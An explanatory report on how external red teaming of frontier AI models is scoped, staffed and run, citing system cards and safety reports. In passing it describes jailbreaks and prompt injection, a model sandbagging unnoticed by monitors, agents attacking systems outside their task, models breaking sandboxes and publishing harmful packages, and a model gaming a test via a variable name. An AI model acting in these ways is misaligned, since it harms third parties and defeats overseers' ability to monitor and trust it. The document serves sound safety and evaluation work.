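# External red teaming of frontier AI models: what it tests, how it is done and how to judge the results

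## What external red teaming is and who does it

External red teaming is the structured probing of an AI model for harmful abilities, outputs or behaviour by people who do not work for the company that built it. Developers arrange it mostly before release, while they can still make changes, and mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They usually publish some account of it in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as a refusal the model learned in training, a filter on its outputs, or a ban on a user's account.

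OpenAI used external red teaming, for example, on GPT-4o, a model that could listen and answer directly in speech. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside people, speaking 45 languages in total, took part in the campaign (a red teaming effort with a defined model, scope, team and period). It ran from early March to late June 2024. Ten people started on early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during development and may differ from the one released. By the last phase, 65 people were talking to near-final versions through the iOS app, as a customer would.

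In rare cases, the model answered in the user's own voice without being asked to. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice much like the user's. Fraudsters would want the ability to copy a voice from a short clip, and the behavior is unnerving even when no fraud is involved.

OpenAI responded by training the model to keep to a few preset voices made with actors, and by adding a classifier, a separate program that checks the audio as the model produces it and cuts it off if the voice is wrong. The company also built a test for the classifier from imitation clips, other preset voices and recordings of people. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 in every 100 alarms were false and would have ended a harmless conversation.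 These are OpenAI's own figures on its own clips, and the company says the model itself still has the weakness. But OpenAI can run the test again on every later version, which it could hardly do with a hundred people. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the company, credits the discovery to red teaming and calls it critical to turn findings into repeatable tests where possible, because campaigns take so much time and money.

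### Where the term comes from

In computer security, a red team imitates a realistic attack to find weaknesses in the defences. AI developers adopted the term and broadened its meaning. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *What is Red Teaming?*, published on 24 October 2023, defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The last item comes from the security sense of the term. The Forum wants testers to examine data, infrastructure and applications as well as what the model writes.

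Six days later President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined AI red teaming as organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Under this definition, red teams use attack-like methods "most often", but they don't have to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that this is broader than the security sense, since a test could meet the definition without involving an attack.

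President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). His later order on frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), does not define red teaming. The 2023 wording is still useful as a description, but it has no legal force.

### Inside or outside, by hand or by machine

Internal red teaming is the same work done by a company's own staff. In Microsoft's case study for the Forum, more than 20 in-house specialists explored the raw GPT-4 model, and more than 50 later tested Bing Chat, the product Microsoft was building on it, in weekly rounds. Microsoft's testers were internal to Bing Chat but arguably external to GPT-4, since they did not work for OpenAI. OpenAI's external campaign on GPT-4 drew on 41 researchers and professionals from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. Ahmad and colleagues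 see a place for internal teams early on, to work out where outsiders should look, and when trade secrets or legal problems make outside access impractical.

In manual red teaming, people write the prompts and judge the answers. In automated red teaming, a program, often another language model, does both. Google DeepMind tried this on a chatbot version of its Gopher model. One model wrote questions likely to provoke a harmful reply, Gopher answered them, and a scoring model picked out the bad answers. According to the Forum, this produced about 500,000 questions, which were at least as effective as human-written attacks at drawing offensive replies.

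Automated attackers are weaker on variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that they tend either to repeat known attacks or to invent new ones that fail. One remedy is to combine people and automation. For the image generator DALL-E 3, people found the kinds of failure, and GPT-4 then used their prompts to write more examples. External testers can work manually, use automation or combine the two.

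### Neighbouring methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It lets people compare models, but its designers have to know beforehand what to test, and they could easily have missed the possibility that a chatbot would unintentionally imitate its user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues recommend external human testers early on, when no reliable benchmark exists and nobody has enough experience with the system to know what a good one would measure.

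In expert probing, specialists try tasks from their own field on a model and rate how much it helps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel that did this for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The experts used a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. They worked through their own biological scenarios from end to end, then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

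Those scores are informed opinions, and an expert can misjudge how a novice would do. An uplift trial measures this by having one group attempt a task with the model and a comparable group attempt it with only the resources they would otherwise have. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

An audit examines the developer more than the model. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run, whether its practice meets some rule or standard, and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope, but it covers a closely related practice, the confirmatory assessment, in which outsiders rerun or review the developer's own tests.

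OpenAI used a review of this kind for gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and retrain. The company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious person could make them by further training. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to run that experiment, so outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method and results, and OpenAI changed its procedure after hearing from them. Reviewing the experiment rather than repeating it was probably sensible, but it provides less evidence than a second experiment would.

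### One term, two meanings

People in the field have not settled which of these activities count as red teaming. OpenAI has used the term in two ways within a year. In the white paper of November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues count capability testing as red teaming. Their sample questions for testers include what a model can do in the natural sciences or in cybersecurity and whether that changes the risk. In one of their examples, which involves no attack on safeguards, scientists judge how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. In its post of November 2025, OpenAI confined red teaming to stress-testing safeguards and supplying data for new evaluations. It called the other activities independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) groups tests of capabilities and of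 safeguards together under "third party evaluations".

The narrow sense is useful because it separates whether someone can get past the safeguards from what they would gain by doing so. A reader who learns only that outsiders "red teamed" a model may mistake an answer to one question for an answer to both. In practice, though, testers often work on the two together. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosecurity organisations versions of the model with and without safeguards. The label is also a poor guide to what happened, since similar work can appear under one heading in a 2024 system card and another in a 2026 card. It is safer to check what the testers tried and on which version of the model.

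In the rest of this report, "external red teaming" has the broad sense given at the outset. It includes benchmarks, expert probing and uplift trials when outside people use them to look for harm, but not audits of a company's procedures.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that diverts it from its user's task. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Self-correction, which becomes relevant with agents, is a model's ability to notice and fix its own errors or wrong actions without being told. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which complicates all other testing because the model may then behave differently.

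### Why bring in outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes. The first is to find new risks, and the voice imitation is their example. The second is to test safeguards. Red teamers got past the block on sexually explicit pictures in OpenAI's DALL-E image generators by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the block before release. The third is to add expertise that the company lacks, such as in medicine, law or the politics of a particular region. This expertise has mattered more as the list of risks has grown since 2022.

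The fourth purpose, independent assessment, differs from the others because it requires outsiders. A chemist employed by the developer could in principle do the same work as an outside chemist, but would not be independent. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. The strength of that argument depends on how independent the testers are, which depends among other things on who pays them and what their contracts let them publish.

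The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 list of functions is shorter: confirming the developer's own assessments, checking safety claims by different methods, and supplementing the developer's expertise or staff. It does not separately list finding risks that nobody had thought of. That is understandable in a document about frameworks that set thresholds for named dangers, but a company that commissioned only those functions might well have missed the voice.

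### Who the testers are

An outside tester is any person or organisation outside the developer that takes part in a campaign or runs its own evaluation. Many are individuals hired for their expertise, such as those on the recent biology panel for GPT-5. Testers in the GPT-4o campaign listed fields ranging from steganography (hiding messages inside other data) to child safety.

Other organisations test models as their main business or a large part of it. For GPT-5, METR measured the model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. SecureBio supplied the Virology Capabilities Test, and Irregular published an assessment of the same model. Apollo Research, known for its work on scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), published a report on o1. These groups can get more access to a model than the public does. OpenAI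 said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that third-party assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models.

Governments have their own testers. In the US, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, with its core function largely unchanged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of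 them on models that were still unreleased, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. It can also test in classified settings, which private testers mostly cannot.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Microsoft agreed to work with it on ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Britain and the United States both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work by the American and British institutes led to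 concrete improvements in its systems.

All of the American testing is voluntary. Trump's order of June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly states that this is not a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. The government finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge how large those gaps might be.

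Finally, public contests let anyone take part, often for prize money. Ahmad and colleagues cite two fairly old examples: a Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which the organisation Humane Intelligence reported on in 2023, and a bounty that Twitter offered in 2021 for finding bias in its algorithms. A contest brings in far more people than a company could recruit one by one. But it is a bad way to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, so contests are better suited to attacking safeguards than to measuring what a model could do without them.

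## Deciding what to test, and how the list has grown since 2022

Deciding what to test usually starts with threat modelling, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a structured process for identifying, analysing and ranking a system's risks. It happens before the campaign and ideally gives each area of testing a hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

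The answer to that question should be specific enough to test. "A small criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software that it couldn't have found alone" works because it includes a harm, a victim and an attacker, so a tester can try it. "Cybersecurity" is too broad. The question ends with "or what" because some harms need no attacker. For example, a lawyer might trust a confidently worded answer and file a citation that the model invented.

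### How a scope takes shape

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a fairly detailed public threat model for Astra, the most capable model the company has released broadly. For hacking, OpenAI started from three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that an attacker needs. It looks at whole operations because a user can split a harmful job across sessions and accounts until every piece looks permissible, which a tester who sends one prompt at a time would miss. OpenAI also considers the possibility that Astra breaks into a system unasked while doing some other job.

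The threat model also depends on who can use the product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to organisations that apply and are approved. An attacker using Fable must first get past the safeguards. With Mythos, the more worrying case is probably a dishonest employee or a stolen account at an approved organisation, and red teaming Fable alone would reveal little about that risk.

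There are always more threats than testers, so the developer ranks the threats. Ahmad and colleagues list factors that can inform the ranking, including early results that suggest where the model has improved, past trouble with the company's content policies, and the expected uses of the system. The company's own staff generally do the first ranking, since they have seen the early results and know how they developed the model. Outsiders therefore begin with the developer's idea of what could go wrong, which affects how independent they are.

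Testers can then change the list. During the GPT-4 campaign, they found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then evaluated whether one model could encrypt or compress a message and another could read it. In biology, outsiders contributed at an earlier stage. To prepare for future models more dangerous than Astra, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. They helped define which obstacles to building a weapon OpenAI should watch, from thinking up an idea to automating the laboratory work, and which evaluations it should use for them.

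How much testers can change what gets tested depends on their instructions. For exploratory work, OpenAI often lets them choose what to test. More structured campaigns set the domains and threat models in advance. It makes sense to use both approaches, since a fixed brief allows comparison with the last model and free exploration is more likely to find problems like the voice imitation in GPT-4o.

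A motivating question links a threat to a test. Appendix A of the white paper gives examples for 16 areas, from privacy to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Many are about what the model can do in a field and where that changes the risk by altering the speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or expertise involved. For medicine and law, Ahmad and colleagues also ask about overconfidence and invented citations. They ask directly about refusals only in the questions on violence and self-harm.

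### Turning "politics and elections" into a brief

The appendix's only question on politics and elections is how the model might help with political strategy, including writing campaign materials, working out which voters to target, and analysing or forecasting public opinion. Nobody could test this question as written, because legal campaigns routinely do all of these things and the question doesn't specify an attacker, a victim or anything to compare the model with.

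Suppose the organisers decide that what worries them is false information about how to vote. The harm is that eligible people miss a deadline or stay at home. The victims are recent citizens in one region who mostly read a language other than the national one. The attackers are three activists with little money, no data analyst and nobody who speaks that language well. These details matter because the model might supply exactly what the activists lack. An illustrative brief could then look like this:

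| Part of the brief | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can three people without data skills or the target language produce believable false voting notices faster, or of better quality, with the model than with a search engine and a translation tool? |
| Tasks | Using an invented region and a made-up voter file, divide voters into groups, write a notice for each group, and revise the notices after feedback |
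| Versions | A helpful-only model to measure ability; the release candidate to measure safeguards |
| Controls | A similar team without the model; matching honest requests, such as reminders from an election office, which the model should fulfil |
| Scoring | Election officials and native speakers rate the notices without knowing which team wrote them; organisers record time and cost |
| Result that would matter | The team with the model matches a fluent professional's ratings in less than a quarter of the other team's time |

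The "quarter" is arbitrary, and another organiser could defend a different figure. But it is important to fix the figure before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to explain away almost any number. The honest requests are also important, because a model that refuses every question about voting would do well on the safeguard test but be useless to an election office.

An election official on the team might object that people in this region ignore printed notices and trust phone calls. An organiser should welcome this correction, which would add speech to the scope and mean testing a different version of the product. The brief also draws on other areas in the appendix, including privacy (the voter file) and persuasiveness, so an organiser who gives each expert one area could easily miss the combination.

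A test on this brief measures what the activists could make, so even a well-run one wouldn't show that anyone believed the notices or stayed at home because of them.

### Published scopes since 2022

The table below compares eight published efforts. In Anthropic's 2022 study, which Ahmad and colleagues cite among published red teaming practices, crowdworkers chose their own lines of attack and made almost 39,000 attempts to draw harmful replies from chatbots. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and mostly lists areas that Anthropic tested itself.

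| Model or study | Main areas | Outside testers | New compared with the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Explicit images, bias, harassment, disinformation | Outside experts | OpenAI's first external campaign for a frontier model; editing part of a picture |
| Anthropic's study (2022) | Harmful text on subjects the testers chose | 324 crowdworkers | Attacks in bulk by non-specialists |
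| GPT-4 (2023) | Natural sciences, cybersecurity, autonomy and power-seeking, law, education | 41 researchers and professionals | Specialists looking for dangerous abilities |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Sexual content, violence, self-harm, misinformation, risks of speech | More than 100 people | Live conversation by voice |
| o1 (2024) | Biological protocols, laboratory safety, scheming | Scientists; Apollo Research | A model that reasons at length before answering |
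| GPT-5 (2025) | Biological weapons, cybersecurity, violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection | More than 400 people | Length of task the model can complete |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Biology, cybersecurity, deception, attacks outside the assigned task, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Five named organisations and four unnamed firms | Whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, alignment, cybersecurity, wellbeing, bias, elections | Outside testing of AI research ability | An agent planning and running a simulated influence operation |

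A rising number of testers is weak evidence of a more thorough campaign, because the counts are not comparable. A crowdworker who spends an afternoon sending a chatbot rude messages and a virologist who works through a protocol each count as one tester, while a firm like Irregular may bring a staff and its own set of tests.

The areas are somewhat easier to compare, but a system card can cover many more areas than outsiders tested. OpenAI's Astra card has sections on health advice, mental health, factual errors and users under 18, all with OpenAI's own evaluations. Outside testers concentrated on biology, hacking, misaligned behaviour and attacks on safeguards.

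### Did testing move beyond jailbreaks?

Most of the dangers that get the most attention today were on the list before GPT-4 came out, so the table does not show a steady move from jailbreaks to dangerous abilities. The two oldest entries partly fit that pattern. DALL-E 2's testers looked for ways round the block on explicit images, and Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to talk chatbots into saying harmful things. But OpenAI was already recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, and it made natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomy and power-seeking (a model gaining resources or influence for itself) priorities of that campaign. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

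Jailbreaks have not become a smaller part of the work either. For Astra, OpenAI used four private firms that worked only on jailbreaks. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, tested prompt injection, and SecureBio tested both the model's biological ability and its biological safeguards. Six of the nine outside organisations in the card therefore spent at least some of their time trying to get past defences.

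The depth of the tests has changed more. A security specialist who read GPT-4's answers could give an opinion on how useful they would be to a hacker, but couldn't easily tell whether the model could hack or only write convincingly about it. Irregular's main test for Astra consisted of 226 challenges in which the model had to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Access has changed too. Some testers could see things that ordinary users can't. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and the jailbreak testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request.

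Testing also has a more explicit purpose now. For GPT-5, OpenAI built each campaign around a specific hypothesis about the model's safety and looked for numerical results it could compare with those from earlier models. Open-ended probing makes such comparisons difficult because two people testing the same model will look in different places.

Some areas of testing are new or nearly new. UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack open-source software projects outside its assigned task, and whether monitors could still rely on its chain of thought. Nobody could have properly run the first test on a chatbot without tools. The newer tests descend from the power-seeking tests on GPT-4, but those mostly examined what a model might be able to do, while the newer ones examine what a model does when it has the chance to cause harm and nobody has asked it to. "Beyond jailbreaks" therefore describes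 the alignment work fairly, but it is misleading for biology and hacking, where testers have studied the original questions in more depth.

### What has shrunk

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. This policy sets out which abilities the company watches for severe harm and what it must do when a model reaches certain levels. The first version, from December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Astra's card has three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

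OpenAI reasoned that it could handle persuasion by other means, such as rules for its models' behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework also reserves tracked status for harms that are severe, measurable and hard to undo, where "severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion doesn't fit those criteria well, because an influence operation that shifts a close election may kill nobody and its effect is very hard to measure. That is also a reason to worry about the criteria, since they tend to exclude political and diffuse harms, however serious.

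Safety work still covers some forms of persuasion, even though the category was dropped. The white paper of November 2024 had two questions under persuasiveness, one about arguments on sensitive topics and one about emotional attachment. OpenAI still tests for emotional attachment, under the name emotional reliance, but with its own simulated users. The main part of the Astra card has no section on arguments about sensitive topics. Anthropic still tests how well an agent can plan and run a covert influence operation, using a helpful-only version of the model.

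Nuclear and radiological weapons have also become a lower priority. They were part of the original CBRN category, and GPT-4's testers included people who worked on nuclear risk, but the 2025 framework moved both kinds of weapon to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI also gives biological evaluations priority over chemical ones, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as the indicator for both. A reader can infer rather little from a test on viruses about whether Astra would help a chemist make a nerve agent.

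A developer that drops a test may still be testing the same area. OpenAI retired two of its cybersecurity evaluations because models now score too high for the results to be informative, and replaced them with harder ones. It also retired a test on proteins after finding, among other problems, that some versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from a variable name that included "single_true". Removing that test probably improved the overall set of tests, even though it made the list shorter.

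### What puts something on the list

New abilities are the most obvious reason the list has grown. Ahmad and colleagues say outside testing was especially useful for DALL-E's editing of parts of an image, for running code, and for o1's better reasoning. Because GPT-4o handles speech, its red teaming covered voices and accents, and OpenAI later used the recordings to check whether the model performed and refused consistently for different speakers. With Astra, the new ability was doing harder tasks without writing down any reasoning. This leaves a monitor with less to read, so UK AISI measured how difficult a maths problem the model could solve that way.

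Company thresholds offer a more systematic way to choose tests. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns whether a model could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly get stuck on laboratory skills that people learn by doing, so it tests whether a model can troubleshoot experiments. The "Critical" threshold concerns whether a model could help an expert develop a new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI expects people to get stuck on ideas and design at this level, so it asks models to predict how changes to proteins and viruses will affect them. In both cases, OpenAI uses the threshold to define a threat model, identifies the likely obstacle, and designs a test around it. If it is wrong about the obstacle, even a well-designed test can measure the wrong ability.

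Anthropic's thresholds have a similar structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines a model as having "CB-1" capability if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" capability if it could replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The two competing companies therefore ask much the same pair of questions, which makes their results easier to compare but may also give them the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to support its case that misalignment risk is under control, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic is right to state this openly, because the rest of the case would be much weaker if that claim were false.

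Thresholds can change, and people can disagree about when a model has crossed one. The August 2026 report includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said clearly what score would have reached it. The disagreement is sharper over AI research, where one of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. According to thezvi, METR had just estimated the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, though for a different internal model of roughly similar ability. With an estimate this close to the threshold, the way testers measure acceleration could determine whether they conclude it has been crossed.

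Incidents have recently become a third source of tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model an extremely difficult hacking task and places a tempting target in a system the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI also began testing whether agents seek out other agents and follow their instructions. UK AISI based a new evaluation on observed cases of models attacking real open-source projects.

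Anthropic also responded to incidents. In its August risk report, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. By November, its card for Mythos 5.2 had a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested that model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

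A developer would have little excuse for letting the same accident happen twice, so testing for the last one is reasonable, but it gives limited assurance about the next one. OpenAI acknowledges that its test with the forbidden target covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

The fourth source is regulation, mainly in Europe. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four specified systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and, with some exceptions, use qualified independent evaluators.

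OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, although harmful manipulation covers much of what OpenAI had stopped tracking under its own framework three months earlier. OpenAI may assess it in documents that go to the EU's AI Office and not to the public, so readers can't tell from system cards alone whether it does. Anyone commissioning a test of a model for the European market should include manipulation in the brief, whether or not the developer's framework does.

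### What outsiders seldom test

Bias is easy to put on a list of things to test and then neglect. Appendix A includes the question of whether a model treats people differently by race, ethnicity, religion or political affiliation when someone uses it for decisions about hiring, education or credit. To answer this properly for hiring, testers would have to put the model into something like a real hiring process, with realistic applications, and compare outcomes. The outside testers in Astra's card did not do this, and Anthropic includes bias in a standard set of evaluations that it runs itself. Ahmad and colleagues would allow such internal testing where good benchmarks exist. But a benchmark of isolated questions does not show how the model would behave in a hiring process, so an employer who buys the model takes on that untested risk.

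Testing in languages other than English is uneven. GPT-4o's testers spoke 45 languages between them, so developers can test in many languages, and Ahmad and colleagues list languages and location as things to consider when choosing a team. The Astra card doesn't break down its outside results by language. The four jailbreak firms may well have tried several, but readers can't tell whether the safeguards work as well in other languages as in English.

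Interactions between agents are a newer gap in testing. OpenAI noticed in internal testing that its agents sometimes communicate with other agents working for the same user, and it says none of the measurements in the card capture this. UK AISI warns more generally that its own work on Astra covered only a small range of undesired behaviours and could have missed others.

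## Choosing testers, model versions and testing time

Once the organisers have a brief, they choose the testers, the version of the model and the length of the test. One poor choice can waste the other two. A virologist learns little about what a model can do from a version that refuses her questions, and even with the right version she can't fit a two-week experiment into four days.

### Who should test

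The choice of testers depends largely on the brief. The test on false voting notices needs election officials and native speakers of the voters' language, and a team of English-speaking security researchers could not replace them. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the right mix of professions, education, ages, genders, locations and languages differs between systems. For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading pictures and with bias in how images represent people mattered more than a background in chemistry.

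Knowing a subject and knowing how to attack a model are separate skills, so it makes sense to pair subject experts with experienced attackers. A doctor, for example, will notice a wrong dosage but may give up after a polite refusal, while an experienced attacker will get past the refusal but may not notice that the dosage is wrong.

The interface also affects who can take part. A tester who can code may try thousands of prompt variations through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. Anyone can use the consumer app, and it is closer to what customers will see. OpenAI has also used special feedback platforms that show several of the model's answers side by side. These make answers easier to compare but steer testers towards set tasks.

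Finding people who can judge a model's answers is getting harder, as Ahmad and colleagues expected in 2024. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, shows how far this has gone in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Experts can often still check answers they couldn't have written, and SecureBio's own biologists found that the model needed human input because its judgement was limited. But a single expert's rating is less reliable than it used to be, so organisers would do well to have two people rate the most worrying answers independently.

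Testers get early access to a model that their competitors don't have. Ahmad and colleagues worry that this gives them an unfair advantage in research or business, and point out that testers may also learn of a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. Organisers therefore need people they can trust with early access and knowledge of jailbreaks, and might ask them not to use the model for their own projects before release.

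Red teaming can also harm testers, who have to think like an abuser or a terrorist and then read the model's replies. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and reduced productivity, especially for members of marginalised groups, though they don't estimate how common either is. But members of these groups are often the best judges of abuse aimed at them, so a campaign may need them to read the material most likely to distress them.

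The white paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent for testers. Consent should be specific, because someone who agrees to "test safety" has not agreed to spend a week reading racist threats. Organisers can also let testers drop a subject without giving a reason. Automated attackers can do some of the repetitive work, so testers read less unpleasant text.

### Which version of the model

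Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, from an unprotected checkpoint to the product on sale. A developer might worry, for example, that criminals will use its model to write fake invoices that seem to come from a company's real suppliers.

Testers can use a checkpoint without safeguards to find out how well the model writes such invoices, early enough to influence the rest of its training. But the checkpoint hasn't yet had post-training, which makes a model more useful and teaches it to refuse, so it is harder to work with and the test may underestimate what the finished model can do. The developer may also need to set this version up specially.

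A checkpoint with partial safeguards has been trained to refuse some requests, so testers can check whether it refuses a plain request for a fake invoice and whether it accepts a disguised one. They also get a better measure of its ability, because post-training has made it more capable.

The third kind adds filters and other safeguards around the model, so testers can see whether a filter catches an invoice that the model writes. This version may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the finished product will have. In that case, testers can't find out whether the company would notice a customer who asks for 500 invoices in an afternoon.

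Testers can answer that question only by testing the deployed product, which also has the tools and links to other services that a criminal would use. But once the product is deployed, criminals have access to it too.

A helpful-only model is better than any of these versions for measuring what someone could do after breaking every safeguard. SecureBio asked both the launch candidate and a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused outright. The helpful-only version set a new high score and evaded a commercial screening program on most attempts, though its method would be inconvenient in practice.

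A helpful-only model can be worse than the ordinary version at some tasks. In one of OpenAI's tests for Astra, which involved predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the helpful-only version did slightly better, at 0.45 against 0.42. Testers should therefore ask for both versions and report the higher score, as OpenAI did on the mutation test.

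According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, access to the model's chain of thought can help testers tell a real limit of ability from a refusal or apparent underperformance. It can also expose a faulty test. OpenAI found the giveaway variable name in its now retired protein-binding test by analysing transcripts.

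This access is becoming less informative, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so it doesn't show that Astra hides things on its own initiative. But if testers find nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would be with an older model.

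### How deep the access should go

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each covering contact with the model, information about it and time. With "black-box" access, testers send prompts and read the responses. "Grey-box" access lets them see or change some of the steps between prompt and response, and "white-box" access gives them access to the model's internal calculations. Each level in the table includes everything in the levels before it.

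| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Further training on the testers' own data; the probability of each word in an answer; the filters' verdicts | Full view of internal calculations and power to change them; direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how well safeguards perform, brief statements about internal results | Detailed account of the developer's own test methods | Contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts |
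| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the results |

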